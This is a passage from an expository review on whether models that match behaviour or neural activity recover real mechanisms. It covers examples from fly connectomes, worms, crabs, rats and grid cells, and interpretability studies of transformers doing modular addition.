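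Cowley and colleagues could silence any combination of units in the model, and they found that most of the 23 units contributed to several aspects of courtship. These included the unit for LPLC2, a cell type best known for triggering escape from looming objects. FlyWire data are consistent with this, since 55.6% of the cell types that receive signals from the studied LC types receive them from at least two. That is only weak support, because neurons can share targets without working together in courtship. The team did not silence the predicted combinations in living flies, so the model's account of how the types work together remains a hypothesis.

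### Recording from some of the neurons

If a model already has the right wiring, a small number of recordings may do much to narrow down the mechanism. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this with pairs of simulated networks. The teacher network stands for the animal. The student network has the same connections but not necessarily the same physiological parameters, such as how strongly each neuron responds to its input. In a talk on the same theory, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran reported that the connectome is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a given task.

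A two-neuron example shows how this happens. Suppose both neurons receive the input u and multiply it by unknown factors a and b, and the output is the sum of their activity. If the task requires an output of 2u, training only has to make a + b equal 2. The teacher might have a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, while the student learns a = 1 and b = 1. The student then does the task perfectly, although the activity of both neurons differs from the teacher's.

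Recording from the first neuron shows that a is 0.5, so b, the value for the second neuron, must be 1.5. The recording determines b only because the connectome shows how each neuron contributes to the output. If the connection strengths were also unknown, many values of b would still fit.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found the same in larger networks, including two based on fly connectomes, one of the larva's circuit for movement and one of the adult's compass. They trained each student to match a small sample of the teacher's neurons. Students given the connectome then predicted the teacher's other neurons well above chance, but students without it did not.

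The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity and not on the number of neurons. Dimensionality is roughly the number of separate signals needed to describe what the whole network is doing. An idealised compass has only two. If the fly's heading is h and a neuron prefers the direction θ, its activity is

cos(h − θ) = cos θ · cos h + sin θ · sin h

A neuron that prefers 0° has activity cos h, and one that prefers 90° has activity sin h. Anyone who knows the preferred directions can calculate every other neuron's activity from those two recordings, whether the ring has 8 neurons or 8,000. For example, a neuron that prefers 30° has activity 0.87 cos h + 0.5 sin h. Real neurons also have unknown gains and thresholds, so predictions of their activity will be less exact.

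The choice of neurons also matters. In the same compass, a neuron that prefers 180° has the activity −cos h, so recording it after the neuron that prefers 0° adds no information, and headings of 90° and 270° still look the same. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory estimates which recordings would most improve predictions of the rest of the network. For an ensemble such as flyvis, it is sensible to avoid cell types on which all the remaining models agree, because recording from them can't distinguish between the models.

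The student networks obeyed the same equations as their teachers, an advantage that a model of a real fly lacks. The theory also assumes that the connectome is correct. The trained compass networks performed badly with another map of the same fly, so errors in the connectome could make predictions for unrecorded neurons wrong even if the model matches the recorded ones.

### How a good fit to recordings can mislead

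Neuroscientists often fit models to recordings without having a connectome. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used two simulated circuits to show how this can go wrong. Both circuits add up an input over time and remember the total.

One circuit is a line attractor, which stores a value by feedback. The simplest example is a unit that multiplies its own activity by exactly 1 at each step. The other is a chain, in which activity passes from one group of neurons to the next without returning. Each group's activity fades quickly, but the circuit holds the value until the activity reaches the end of the chain.

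Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a standard model with five internal variables. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both looked like line attractors. A common score for this is

log₂(τ₁ / τ₂)

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest times over which the model's patterns of activity decay. Researchers have taken a score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, which means that one pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. The chain itself has no such pattern.

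The fitted model could hold the memory only through feedback, because it was too small to be a chain. If each variable decays in 20 milliseconds, a chain needs about 100 stages to hold a memory for 2 seconds, and five stages would hold it for only about 100 milliseconds. A variable that excites itself with strength w, however, decays in 20/(1 − w) milliseconds, which is 2 seconds when w is 0.99.

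Qian and colleagues also proved, for linear networks driven by noise, that a fitted model recovers a line attractor when the circuit has one. The error is mainly that fitted models show line attractors the circuit lacks, so finding one in a fitted model is weak evidence that the animal has one. In nonlinear networks, the fitted models could also show stable states and rhythms that the original circuits did not have.

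They advise disturbing the neurons directly. Pushing a line attractor's activity along its line changes the stored value for a long time. In a chain, the effect of a push travels along the chain and disappears at the end, so the effect of a push near the end disappears almost at once.

A wiring map can prevent some of these mistakes. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes two models fitted to activity from a simulated zebrafish, in which one group of neurons depends on input from another. The model fitted without wiring information mostly lacked this input and produced the activity through feedback within the receiving group, much as Qian and colleagues' model did with the chain. The researchers gave the second model a list of which connections between the groups were possible, but not their strengths. It recovered the pattern of strengths and signs. When the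 researchers pushed its activity to an extreme, it returned to normal much as the simulated fish did, whereas the first model oscillated.

Good predictions are a poor guide to the right model in other tests too. Nautilus describes a 2020 study in which Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel fitted flexible models to artificial data from known systems. Some of the models that predicted the data best were the least like the system that produced it. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* likewise describes accurate reconstruction of neural activity as an unreliable sign that a model has the right dynamics.

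The problem can arise even within a single neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations are the standard model of how a nerve impulse arises, and their hidden variables describe the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested models trained on a neuron's input current and voltage, and concluded that recovering these hidden variables does not establish that a model has the right mechanism.

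Predicting the effects of a disturbance is a harder test than reconstructing ordinary activity. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares networks fitted to recordings of neural activity. Some of the networks have biological features, such as spiking neurons and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells. Some of these features improved predictions of the effects of disturbing neurons with light, both in simulated data and in mice.

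### Choosing stimuli on which models disagree

Experimenters can also learn more from each measurement by choosing the stimulus well, as with the single flash that distinguishes the two motion detectors. For large networks, nobody can find such a stimulus by inspecting the equations, but a program can search for one.

Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte did this for models of human vision in *Controversial stimuli* (2020). Suppose that network A and network B both recognise handwritten digits and give each digit a probability between 0 and 1. To find an image that A takes for a 3 and B for a 7, a program can adjust the pixels to raise this score:

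min{ A(3), 1 − A(7), B(7), 1 − B(3) }

The score is high only if each network gives a high value to its own answer and a low value to the other network's answer. If A gives 0.95 to 3 and 0.05 to 7, while B gives 0.1 to 3 and 0.9 to 7, the score is 0.9. For a clearly written 3 that both networks classify correctly, B(7) is close to zero, and so is the score.

Golan and colleagues made controversial images, which two networks classify differently, for many pairs of networks and asked people what they saw. On ordinary digits, the networks agreed with people and with each other nearly all the time, so those images could hardly show which network was most like people. On the controversial digits, a network that had learned what each digit looks like predicted people's answers better than networks that had learned only to attach labels. On small photographs, a hybrid of the two approaches did best.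 No network fully explained people's answers in either case.

The method compares only the models someone has thought to include, and the best of them may still be wrong. It also can't distinguish between models that give the same output for every possible stimulus. In that case, the experimenter has to look inside the organism, for example by recording from neurons.

Cowley and colleagues propose a similar use for their ten knockout networks. An experimenter would show a male the sequences for which the networks' predictions differ most and record from his LC neurons. This should rule out more of the networks than showing him sequences for which their predictions agree.

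### Measuring the effect of one neuron on another

The most ambitious plan is to measure the missing connection strengths directly. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring the "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron affects every other neuron in a living fly.

Recording two neurons and seeing that they are active together is not enough, because a third neuron may drive both. Suppose that a laser L excites neuron X, that X has an effect of unknown strength β on neuron Y, and that an unrecorded neuron Z excites both:

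X = L + Z

Y = βX + Z

If L and Z are independent and have the same variance, the usual method of fitting a line to X and Y gives a slope of β + 0.5. Even if X has no effect on Y, it seems to have an effect of 0.5, and collecting more data doesn't remove this error.

Pospisil and colleagues avoid this with a method from statistics called instrumental variables. The experimenter makes the laser flicker at random, so its signal has nothing to do with Z. Anything in Y that follows the laser must have come through X. The estimate is

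β = cov(L, Y) / cov(L, X)

where cov, the covariance, measures how far two signals vary together. In the example, cov(L, Y) is β times the variance of L, and cov(L, X) is the variance of L. Their ratio is β, whatever Z does.

These effects are hard to measure because there are so many of them. A fly's brain has about 10¹⁰ pairs of neurons, of which only about 0.01% are connected. In a simulation of 121,327 neurons, most of the error came from small false effects between unconnected neurons. Pospisil and colleagues therefore use the connectome to make a starting guess for each effect. For connected neurons, the guess is proportional to the number of synapses, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. For unconnected neurons, it is zero, with very little uncertainty.

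The method then uses the laser data to correct the guess. If an unconnected pair has a starting guess of zero with a variance of 0.01, and a short experiment gives an effect of 0.5 with a variance of 1, the combined estimate is 0.005. If a much longer experiment also gives 0.5 but with a variance of 0.001, the estimate rises to 0.45. An error in the connectome can therefore increase the amount of data needed, but enough data will correct it. In the simulations, using the connectome reduced the error in the estimates at least tenfold for the same amount of data, even though Pospisil and colleagues had deliberately made the starting guess inaccurate.

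They also use the connectome to decide which neurons to measure first. In a linear simulation of the brain, each step multiplies some patterns of activity by a fixed factor, the eigenvalue, without changing their shape. Patterns with large eigenvalues last longest and should have the greatest effect on the rest of the brain. Most of the leading patterns involve only small groups of neurons, so an experimenter could study one group at a time. One of the groups they examined matches a known circuit for subtracting opposite directions of motion.

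However, the eigenvalues shrink slowly, and the 1,000th is still about a tenth of the largest. Activity in the whole brain may therefore have many dimensions. If so, predicting all of it would take many recordings under Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory, even if a few are enough for a single circuit.

Pospisil and colleagues tested the plan only in simulations. In a real fly, the laser must affect the rest of the brain only through the chosen neurons. This would fail if the fly could see the light. The effects may also change with the animal's state, so measurements from a resting fly might not apply to one that is walking or courting. The estimates are linear too, whereas real neurons have thresholds and can respond to two signals together in ways that neither signal alone would predict. Even a complete effectome would therefore approximate the fly's mechanism only near the conditions in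 which it was measured.

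## Evidence from other animals

Measuring the fly's effectome is still only a plan, but researchers have measured something close to an effectome in the head of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to excite the worm's neurons one at a time and imaged the others to see which responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head, counting each direction separately.

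Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system since 1986, so Randi and colleagues could calculate how signals should spread. The measured signals differed from these predictions. One reason is that neurons can also communicate without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides that drift to other cells with the right receptors. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, some responses disappeared, including some between neurons with no direct connection. Some neuropeptide signals acted in less than a second, so they may help control behaviour from moment to moment.

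The measured map also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on the wiring did. Randi and colleagues held the worms still, so the map might differ in crawling worms. The result is still a reason to doubt models of the fly, most of which leave out neuropeptides. The worm network in the digital sphinx, whose connection strengths were set by synapse counts, was probably not a good simulation of a worm either.

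Another test is to compare individual animals. If crabs or rats that behave alike have different internal mechanisms, a model that behaves like them can't match the mechanisms of all of them.

### The crab's stomach rhythm

Crabs and lobsters filter food with stomach muscles controlled by a cluster of about 30 neurons. One circuit in the cluster produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons (PD, LP and PY) fire bursts in a fixed order. Biologists know how these neurons connect. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder tested how precisely the connection strengths and cell properties must be tuned to produce this rhythm.

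They simulated a circuit of three cells, one for each group. As *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* explains, the PD cell in this model also stands for the pacemaker neuron that is electrically coupled to the real PD neurons, and seven inhibitory synapses connect the cells. Prinz and colleagues used five versions of the PD cell, five of LP and six of PY, each with a different mixture of ion channels. Four of the synapses had five possible strengths and the other three had six, which gives

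5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 4 million of the model circuits (20%) produced bursts in the right order. When Prinz and colleagues also required the timing to fall within the range measured in real animals, 452,516 remained, about 2% of the total. The rhythm therefore rules out most of the circuits, but many of those that remain have very different synapses and ion channels.

A later search with a simpler model gave a similar result. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes circuits that all produced bursts in the same order and with similar timing. Across these circuits, seven of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of the range the search allowed.

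Marder's laboratory then looked for this variation in real crabs. In 2006, David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder reported that three potassium currents in the LP neuron varied two- to fourfold from one animal to another. Three years later, the group reported that the strength of two synapses also varied considerably. All the crabs produced a normal rhythm.

The 2009 study found strong correlations between the values, which suggests that a change in one part of the circuit can compensate for a change in another. Correlations also appear in models. According to *Using Multi-Compartment Ensemble Modeling As an Investigative Tool*, the same two currents tend to rise and fall together in working models of crustacean neurons and in models of a type of neuron from the hippocampus.

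Compensation causes a problem for models built from average measurements. If a circuit works only when two conductances multiply to 4, one crab might have conductances of 1 and 4, and another 4 and 1. The averages are 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so a circuit with the average values wouldn't work. Marder and colleagues demonstrated this failure in a model neuron in 2002. Models of the fly also combine measurements from many animals, so they could fail in the same way.

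*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes "cryptic" differences that don't affect the normal rhythm but can appear when the circuit is disturbed. When Marder's group warmed the crab's circuit, the rhythm sped up but kept its order until about 23 °C. At higher temperatures it broke down in different ways in different animals.

The crabs still have the same cell types, connected in the same way and firing in the same order, so their circuits match in their components and probably in their algorithms. But the rhythm doesn't determine the physiological parameters, even for someone who knows all the wiring, and no single set of values is correct for the species.

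### Rats that make similar choices in different ways

Individuals can also differ in the computation itself. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, trained rats to respond to 1.3 seconds of randomly timed sound pulses, each coming from the left or right and either high or low in pitch. The rule changed between blocks of trials, so the same sounds could require opposite responses. In some blocks, the rat had to turn towards the side with more pulses. In others, it had to turn right if most pulses were high and left if most were low, whichever side they came from.

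To do this, a rat has to add up the relevant evidence and ignore the rest. Pagan and colleagues assume that a line attractor stores the running total, so that a position further along the line means more evidence for turning right. A pulse can push the brain's activity along the line or sideways, off it. Sideways activity fades, but as it fades the circuit may convert some of it into movement along the line. In a simplified version with one sideways direction, the lasting effect of a pulse is

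effect = i₁ + s × i₂

where i₁ is the push along the line, i₂ is the push sideways, and s is the fraction of the sideways push that the circuit converts. To do the task, the brain needs this effect to be larger when the pulse is relevant. It can do so in three ways, or with a mixture of them:

| Solution | Relevant pulse | Irrelevant pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | i₁ = 1, i₂ = 0, s = 1 | i₁ = 0, i₂ = 0, s = 1 |
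| Indirect input modulation | i₁ = 0, i₂ = 1, s = 1 | i₁ = 0, i₂ = 0, s = 1 |
| Selection vector modulation | i₁ = 0, i₂ = 1, s = 1 | i₁ = 0, i₂ = 1, s = 0 |

In every row, the effect is 1 for a relevant pulse and 0 for an irrelevant one. The first two solutions change the signal that reaches the decision circuit, and the last changes what the circuit does with it.

The solutions also differ in speed. With direct modulation, relevant and irrelevant pulses immediately have different effects on the position along the line. With the other two, the difference starts at zero and grows as the sideways activity fades. If that activity decays with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, the difference reaches 39% of its final size after 0.05 seconds and 99% after 0.5 seconds.

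Pagan and colleagues recorded from 3,495 neurons in two frontal areas of seven rats. They first averaged the activity over similar trials, as earlier researchers had done with monkeys doing a visual version of the task. The averages were similar in rats and monkeys. But artificial networks that Pagan and colleagues had built to solve the task in different ways also produced similar averages, so the averages couldn't show which solution an animal was using.

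The team then estimated how the rats' neurons responded to single pulses. In some cases the responses to relevant and irrelevant pulses differed immediately, and in others the difference grew gradually. This pattern varied between rats, and even between location and pitch in the same rat.

The speed of this response should also affect the rat's choices. If the difference takes time to grow, pulses just before the decision should count almost as much when they are irrelevant as when they are relevant. Pagan and colleagues measured how much each moment of sound influenced the choices and compared the results with the neural recordings. The correlation across the seven rats and both features was −0.73. A negative correlation was expected because the two measures run in opposite directions in time. They used pulses from the first half of each trial for the neural measure and from the second half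 for the behavioural one, so shared noise couldn't explain the correlation.

The rats' behaviour therefore did contain evidence of their different mechanisms, but finding it required measuring the influence of each pulse, not just the proportion of correct choices. The evidence is incomplete, because the speed distinguishes direct modulation from the other two solutions but doesn't distinguish those two from each other.

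The analysis depends on the line attractor, which nobody can observe directly. During the sounds, the activity related to the rats' choices moved along a nearly straight line, and the lines for the two versions of the task differed by only 1.6 degrees on average. A straight path alone doesn't prove that activity can rest at every point on it, but the correlation with behaviour independently supports the theory.

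Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 artificial networks on the rats' task from different random starting points, and most ended up close to pure selection vector modulation. An earlier study had found this solution in trained networks and proposed that the brain uses it. The rats varied much more, so the networks alone would have given a misleading picture of them. Agreement among separately trained networks may therefore reflect the training method and not the animal.

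### Whether learning to navigate produces grid cells

Researchers have long disputed a similar inference about grid cells. A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever an animal reaches one of several places arranged in a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells are found in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and many neuroscientists think they help with path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements.

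Several groups trained recurrent networks to do path integration and found units with grid-like activity. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues report in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that such networks develop hexagonal grid cells when their units cannot have negative activity. If the task alone were enough to produce grid cells, a model that navigated well would be good evidence about how the brain navigates.

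Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. Most were accurate to within 10 cm, but few developed anything like grid cells. The test for grid cells was generous, because a network passed if even one unit scored high enough for hexagonal symmetry. The researchers had also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before.

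Whether grid cells appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. None appeared when it gave its coordinates, or when each output unit responded most at one location and less further away. They appeared only when each output unit also had a ring of inhibition around its preferred location, and only for rings of a particular shape. The output units represent place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire at particular locations, but real place cells have no such ring.

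A one-dimensional example shows why the ring matters. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of the activity at one point and its two neighbours. From left to right, the weights are 1, 2 and 1 without inhibition, and −1, 2 and −1 with it. If the activity is 1 everywhere, the output is 4 without inhibition and 0 with it. If the activity alternates between 1 and −1, the output at points with activity 1 is 0 without inhibition and 4 with it. A target with inhibition therefore favours a repeating pattern, which in two dimensions can be a hexagonal lattice.

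The target width that the programmers chose also set the spacing of the grids in the trained networks. Each network generally had only one spacing, whereas an animal has several, each about 1.4 times the one before. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units varied sizes and several preferred locations, as real place cells have, the networks still tracked their position accurately but the grids disappeared. In *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (McGovern Institute, 2022), Fiete calls the requirements for producing grids "very specific, not physiological".

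Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory already explained which targets would work, and that the grids survived changes in the target's width. They also released code that produced grid-like units from targets without inhibition. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered that the reply had tested only widths from 11 to 13 cm. From 8 to 20 cm, grids depended heavily on the width, even in networks as large as those in the reply. The new code used a different network design and randomly switched off half of certain units during training. The grid-like patterns it produced were square, not hexagonal, and they disappeared without that step, though the network still tracked its position.

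It is harder to answer the same paper's further point that networks with no information about movement can develop grids if they learn to reproduce the same targets. Those networks can't be doing path integration, so the targets must be responsible.

Path integration may still explain part of the pattern. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a network that only has to represent position efficiently can develop cells that fire in hexagonal lattices, but the lattices point in different directions. Adding path integration lines them up, as in animals. According to the same review, no one has reported a trained model that updates its position the way the leading hand-built models do, with cells that combine a grid with other signals. A network whose cells are tuned like an animal's may therefore still use a different algorithm.

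In 2021, Aran Nayebi and colleagues also compared these networks directly with the brain, by fitting recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex with weighted mixtures of a network's units. The best networks explained the recordings nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling, because such networks have few grid cells and only one grid spacing.

They suggest that some networks score well because they offer a greater variety of patterns to mix. A common measure of this variety is the participation ratio,

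(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of one independent pattern in the network's activity. Four patterns with equal variance give a ratio of 4, and a single pattern gives a ratio of 1. Networks with higher ratios did predict the mouse recordings better. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that this correlation is not strong evidence, but other groups found the same relationship in monkey vision and human hearing.

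### The virtual rodent

The strongest evidence that a model can recover something about the brain by copying behaviour comes from a simulated rat. In 2024, Diego Aldarondo, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues at Harvard and Google DeepMind published a study based on 607 hours of video of six real rats moving freely. They reconstructed the rats' poses in three dimensions and recorded neurons in either the motor cortex or the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. They then trained a network through motion imitation, so that it made a simulated rat's body repeat the recorded movements.

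The network receives the body's current state and the movement that should come next, and computes the commands needed to produce it. Engineers call this calculation inverse dynamics. A description of the movement is not enough for this calculation, because a leg hanging in the air and a leg supporting the body may have the same joint angles but need different forces.

When the simulated rat copied a recorded movement, the researchers used the activity of the network's units to predict the real rat's neural activity during that movement. In both brain regions, these predictions were better than those from any feature of the rat's movements. The network had learned only to move the body, without using the neural recordings, although the researchers did fit the weights that linked its units to each neuron.

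The conclusions also held after the researchers corrected an error in their data. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) report in *Author Correction* that a software fault had removed some spikes and led them to exclude many usable neurons. Fixing it raised the number of recorded neurons from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex. The effects were of similar size after the correction.

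The kind of match is less clear. It isn't a component match, because no unit in the network stands for a particular neuron, and the same network predicts two regions with different anatomy. It could be a partial algorithmic match if the rat's brain also computes the commands for a desired movement. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) describes the two regions as candidates for this role, which is a reasonable reading of the evidence.

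The network might fit the recordings better than joint angles do only because it offers a richer set of patterns, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspect of the grid-cell networks. *Embodied sensorimotor control* reports that the inverse dynamics network also fitted the recordings better than alternative representational models did, which is some evidence against this explanation. That evidence is weaker if the alternatives had less varied activity. A network with a similar participation ratio but a different task would be a particularly useful control.

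The virtual rodent's network contains some random variation, and the structure of this variation across behaviours also predicted how the variability of the rats' neurons changed. A richer set of patterns would not so easily explain this result. By disturbing the network's internal variables, the researchers found evidence that it follows the minimal intervention principle, which means correcting errors only when they interfere with the goal. For example, if two joints have to turn by 10 degrees in total, 4 and 6 work as well as 5 and 5, so a controller that follows the principle does not correct the difference. These findings support the idea that the network and the rat's brain share a principle of control, though many different networks could follow it.

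Predicting a brain region's activity doesn't show that the region controls the movement. In 2015, Ölveczky's laboratory reported that rats could still perform a precisely timed sequence of lever presses after losing their motor cortex, if they had learned the sequence beforehand. For some movements, then, the motor cortex may carry signals related to control while other regions produce the movement.

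The body is another source of uncertainty. The simulated rat has motors at its joints instead of muscles, and according to *Embodied sensorimotor control*, an inaccurate body can distort estimates of the brain's control signals. Wang-Chen and Ramdya warn more generally that simulations can easily produce plausible results that give researchers too much confidence.

The network also did not model how a rat decides what to do. It copied whatever movement the researchers gave it, and *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) describes it as purely imitative. That paper presents a newer system, SCAMPER, which can generate its own movements. In one mode, the simulated rat moved naturally but usually continued the kind of behaviour it had started with. In the other, which uses a separately trained component, it switched between behaviours and showed about as much variety as the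 recorded rats. A controller can therefore produce realistic movements without choosing them as a rat does.

### When copying behaviour recovered neural structure

The virtual rodent predicted the activity of a population of neurons from a mixture of units, while the grid-cell models were meant to explain the tuning of single cells, which is much harder. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if a hard task requires a quantity, such as an animal's position, most networks that do the task will represent it somewhere. But that quantity can be spread over individual neurons in many ways, and the task alone rarely determines which one the brain uses. The courtship networks are another example, since behaviour alone gave them the right information but not the right cell types.

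The simulated rat's body probably also helped, because its weight and joints greatly limited which commands would produce a given movement. Any successful controller therefore had to calculate something similar. No such limit applies to how a navigation network outputs its position, so the programmers were free to choose a format that produces grids. Controlling a whole body is also a harder task, and under the contravariance principle, harder tasks should have fewer solutions.

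However, a realistic body doesn't guarantee that any particular part of a model matches the animal. The digital sphinx also had a realistic body, but any resemblance to the fly's own control signals is more likely to be in the trained decoder than in the worm's neurons.

Pagan and colleagues' experiment on rats suggests a stricter test for the virtual rodent. In that experiment, different mechanisms produced the same average activity, and only the responses to brief, precisely timed pulses distinguished them. An experimenter could nudge a rat in the middle of a movement, apply the same nudge to the simulated body, and compare how the rat's neurons and the network respond over the next fraction of a second. Two controllers that produce the same undisturbed movement may correct for a nudge differently, so a network that predicted the rat's neural response to the nudge would be much better supported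 than one that predicted only its ordinary activity.

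## Artificial networks with the same outputs and different internals

Researchers can measure every unit of an artificial network and change every connection, so they can check directly whether networks with the same outputs also have the same internal mechanisms.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers with a modulus of 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, because it had memorised the answers. It took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Its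 answers to the training pairs were the same before and after, although the mechanism behind them had changed.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the later mechanism from the network's connections and activity. The network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On a clock face each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it has to multiply them:

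cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between successive numbers. The correct answer scores 1. On a circle of 113 numbers, the next best answer scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish the two reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, each with a different frequency, that arrange the numbers in different orders. Only the correct answer scores well on all five. When the researchers removed these five circles from the calculation, the network did no better than guessing. Removing all the other frequencies instead slightly improved its performance.

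In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the Clock and described an alternative. Using a modulus of 59, they compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they had fixed. Attention adjusts how much each input counts, which gives the network a way to multiply. With attention fixed, the network averaged the two points instead.

On a clock face, all pairs of hours that add up to 1 have midpoints on one line through the centre. If the circle has radius 1, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, 0.26 from the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 1 also lies at 15°, but 0.97 from the centre, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the opposite side, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the direction of 1 o'clock, so the network can find the answer from the line. Zhong and colleagues named this method the Pizza because each answer has its own pair of slices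 inside the circle.

Unlike the Clock, the Pizza can't distinguish between pairs of opposite numbers on a single circle, because their midpoints are all at the centre. On a circle of 12 numbers, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the pairs have different sums. A circle of 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs have midpoints close to the centre and are easy to confuse. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

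The complete networks both got every sum right. Their scores for the possible answers were different, however, because the Pizza's score has an extra factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for every sum, while the Pizza gives it 0.97 for 0 + 1 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. The networks therefore behave the same to someone who sees only the chosen answers, but someone who also sees the scores could tell them apart, much as timing would distinguish the two pocket calculators. On each of the Pizza network's three main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

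Small changes in design were enough to switch between the Pizza and Clock methods. As Zhong and colleagues gradually adjusted the strength of attention, the method changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and the change came later in wider networks. Some networks seemed to mix the two methods. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clean circles. The researchers left the rest, some of which used lines or more complicated curves, for later study.

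### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, suppose 10 and 3 are added on a 12-hour clock. Their remainders after division by 3 are 1 and 0, which add up to 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. Their remainders after division by 4 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5 and so leave 1, so the answer must also be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is 1, the only number in both groups.

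A prime number such as 59 can't be split like this. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use looser groups of numbers that are close together on one of the circles. Each neuron responds to one such group, and combining several circles singles out the answer. They calculated that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed this pattern. In many networks, they could also replace the first-layer neurons with simple waves without reducing accuracy.

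They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs for breadth-first search, which explores a network by visiting all of a point's neighbours before going further. The programs might store their lists of points in different forms, but a programmer would still say they use the same algorithm.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from an overlapping team, disputes the original finding more directly. The researchers downloaded trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and examined the signals entering the first layer of neurons after attention. These signals should lie on a ring if the Clock network had already added the angles, but they filled a disc, as in the Pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results for the two designs, and the researchers conclude that the Clock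 does not arise in practice. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, produced a doughnut-shaped surface. The researchers count this as the same family because flattening the surface in the right way gives the disc.

Part of this disagreement is about facts, since the signals either lie on a ring or they don't. The rest depends on what the comparison covers:

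| What is compared | Do the "Clock" and "Pizza" networks match? |
|---|---|
| Chosen answers | Yes |
| Scores for the correct answer | No, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| Signals entering the first layer of neurons | Yes, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| General strategy | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |

Two systems match algorithmically only if they compute the same intermediate quantities, and a researcher has to decide how finely to describe those quantities. A more abstract description makes matches easier to find but less informative. The abstract description that McCracken and colleagues propose still excludes some mechanisms, including the memorisation that Nanda and colleagues' network relied on at first.

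Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, tried to quantify the difference between memorised answers and a shared rule. With a modulus of 5, there are 25 pairs. Each pair has five scores, but only the four independent differences between them affect the prediction. A table of stored answers therefore allows 25 × 4 = 100 independent changes, while a single rule used for every pair allows only 4, because each change affects all the pairs.

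Trained networks gave exactly these counts, but the same network could give either one. An ordinary network had a count of 100 when Lžičař allowed any change to its connections, and 4 when he counted only the part of each change that respected the shared rule. Networks with random connections had the same counts before any training. The count therefore depends on which changes the researcher allows, and isn't enough by itself to identify which mechanism a network has learned.

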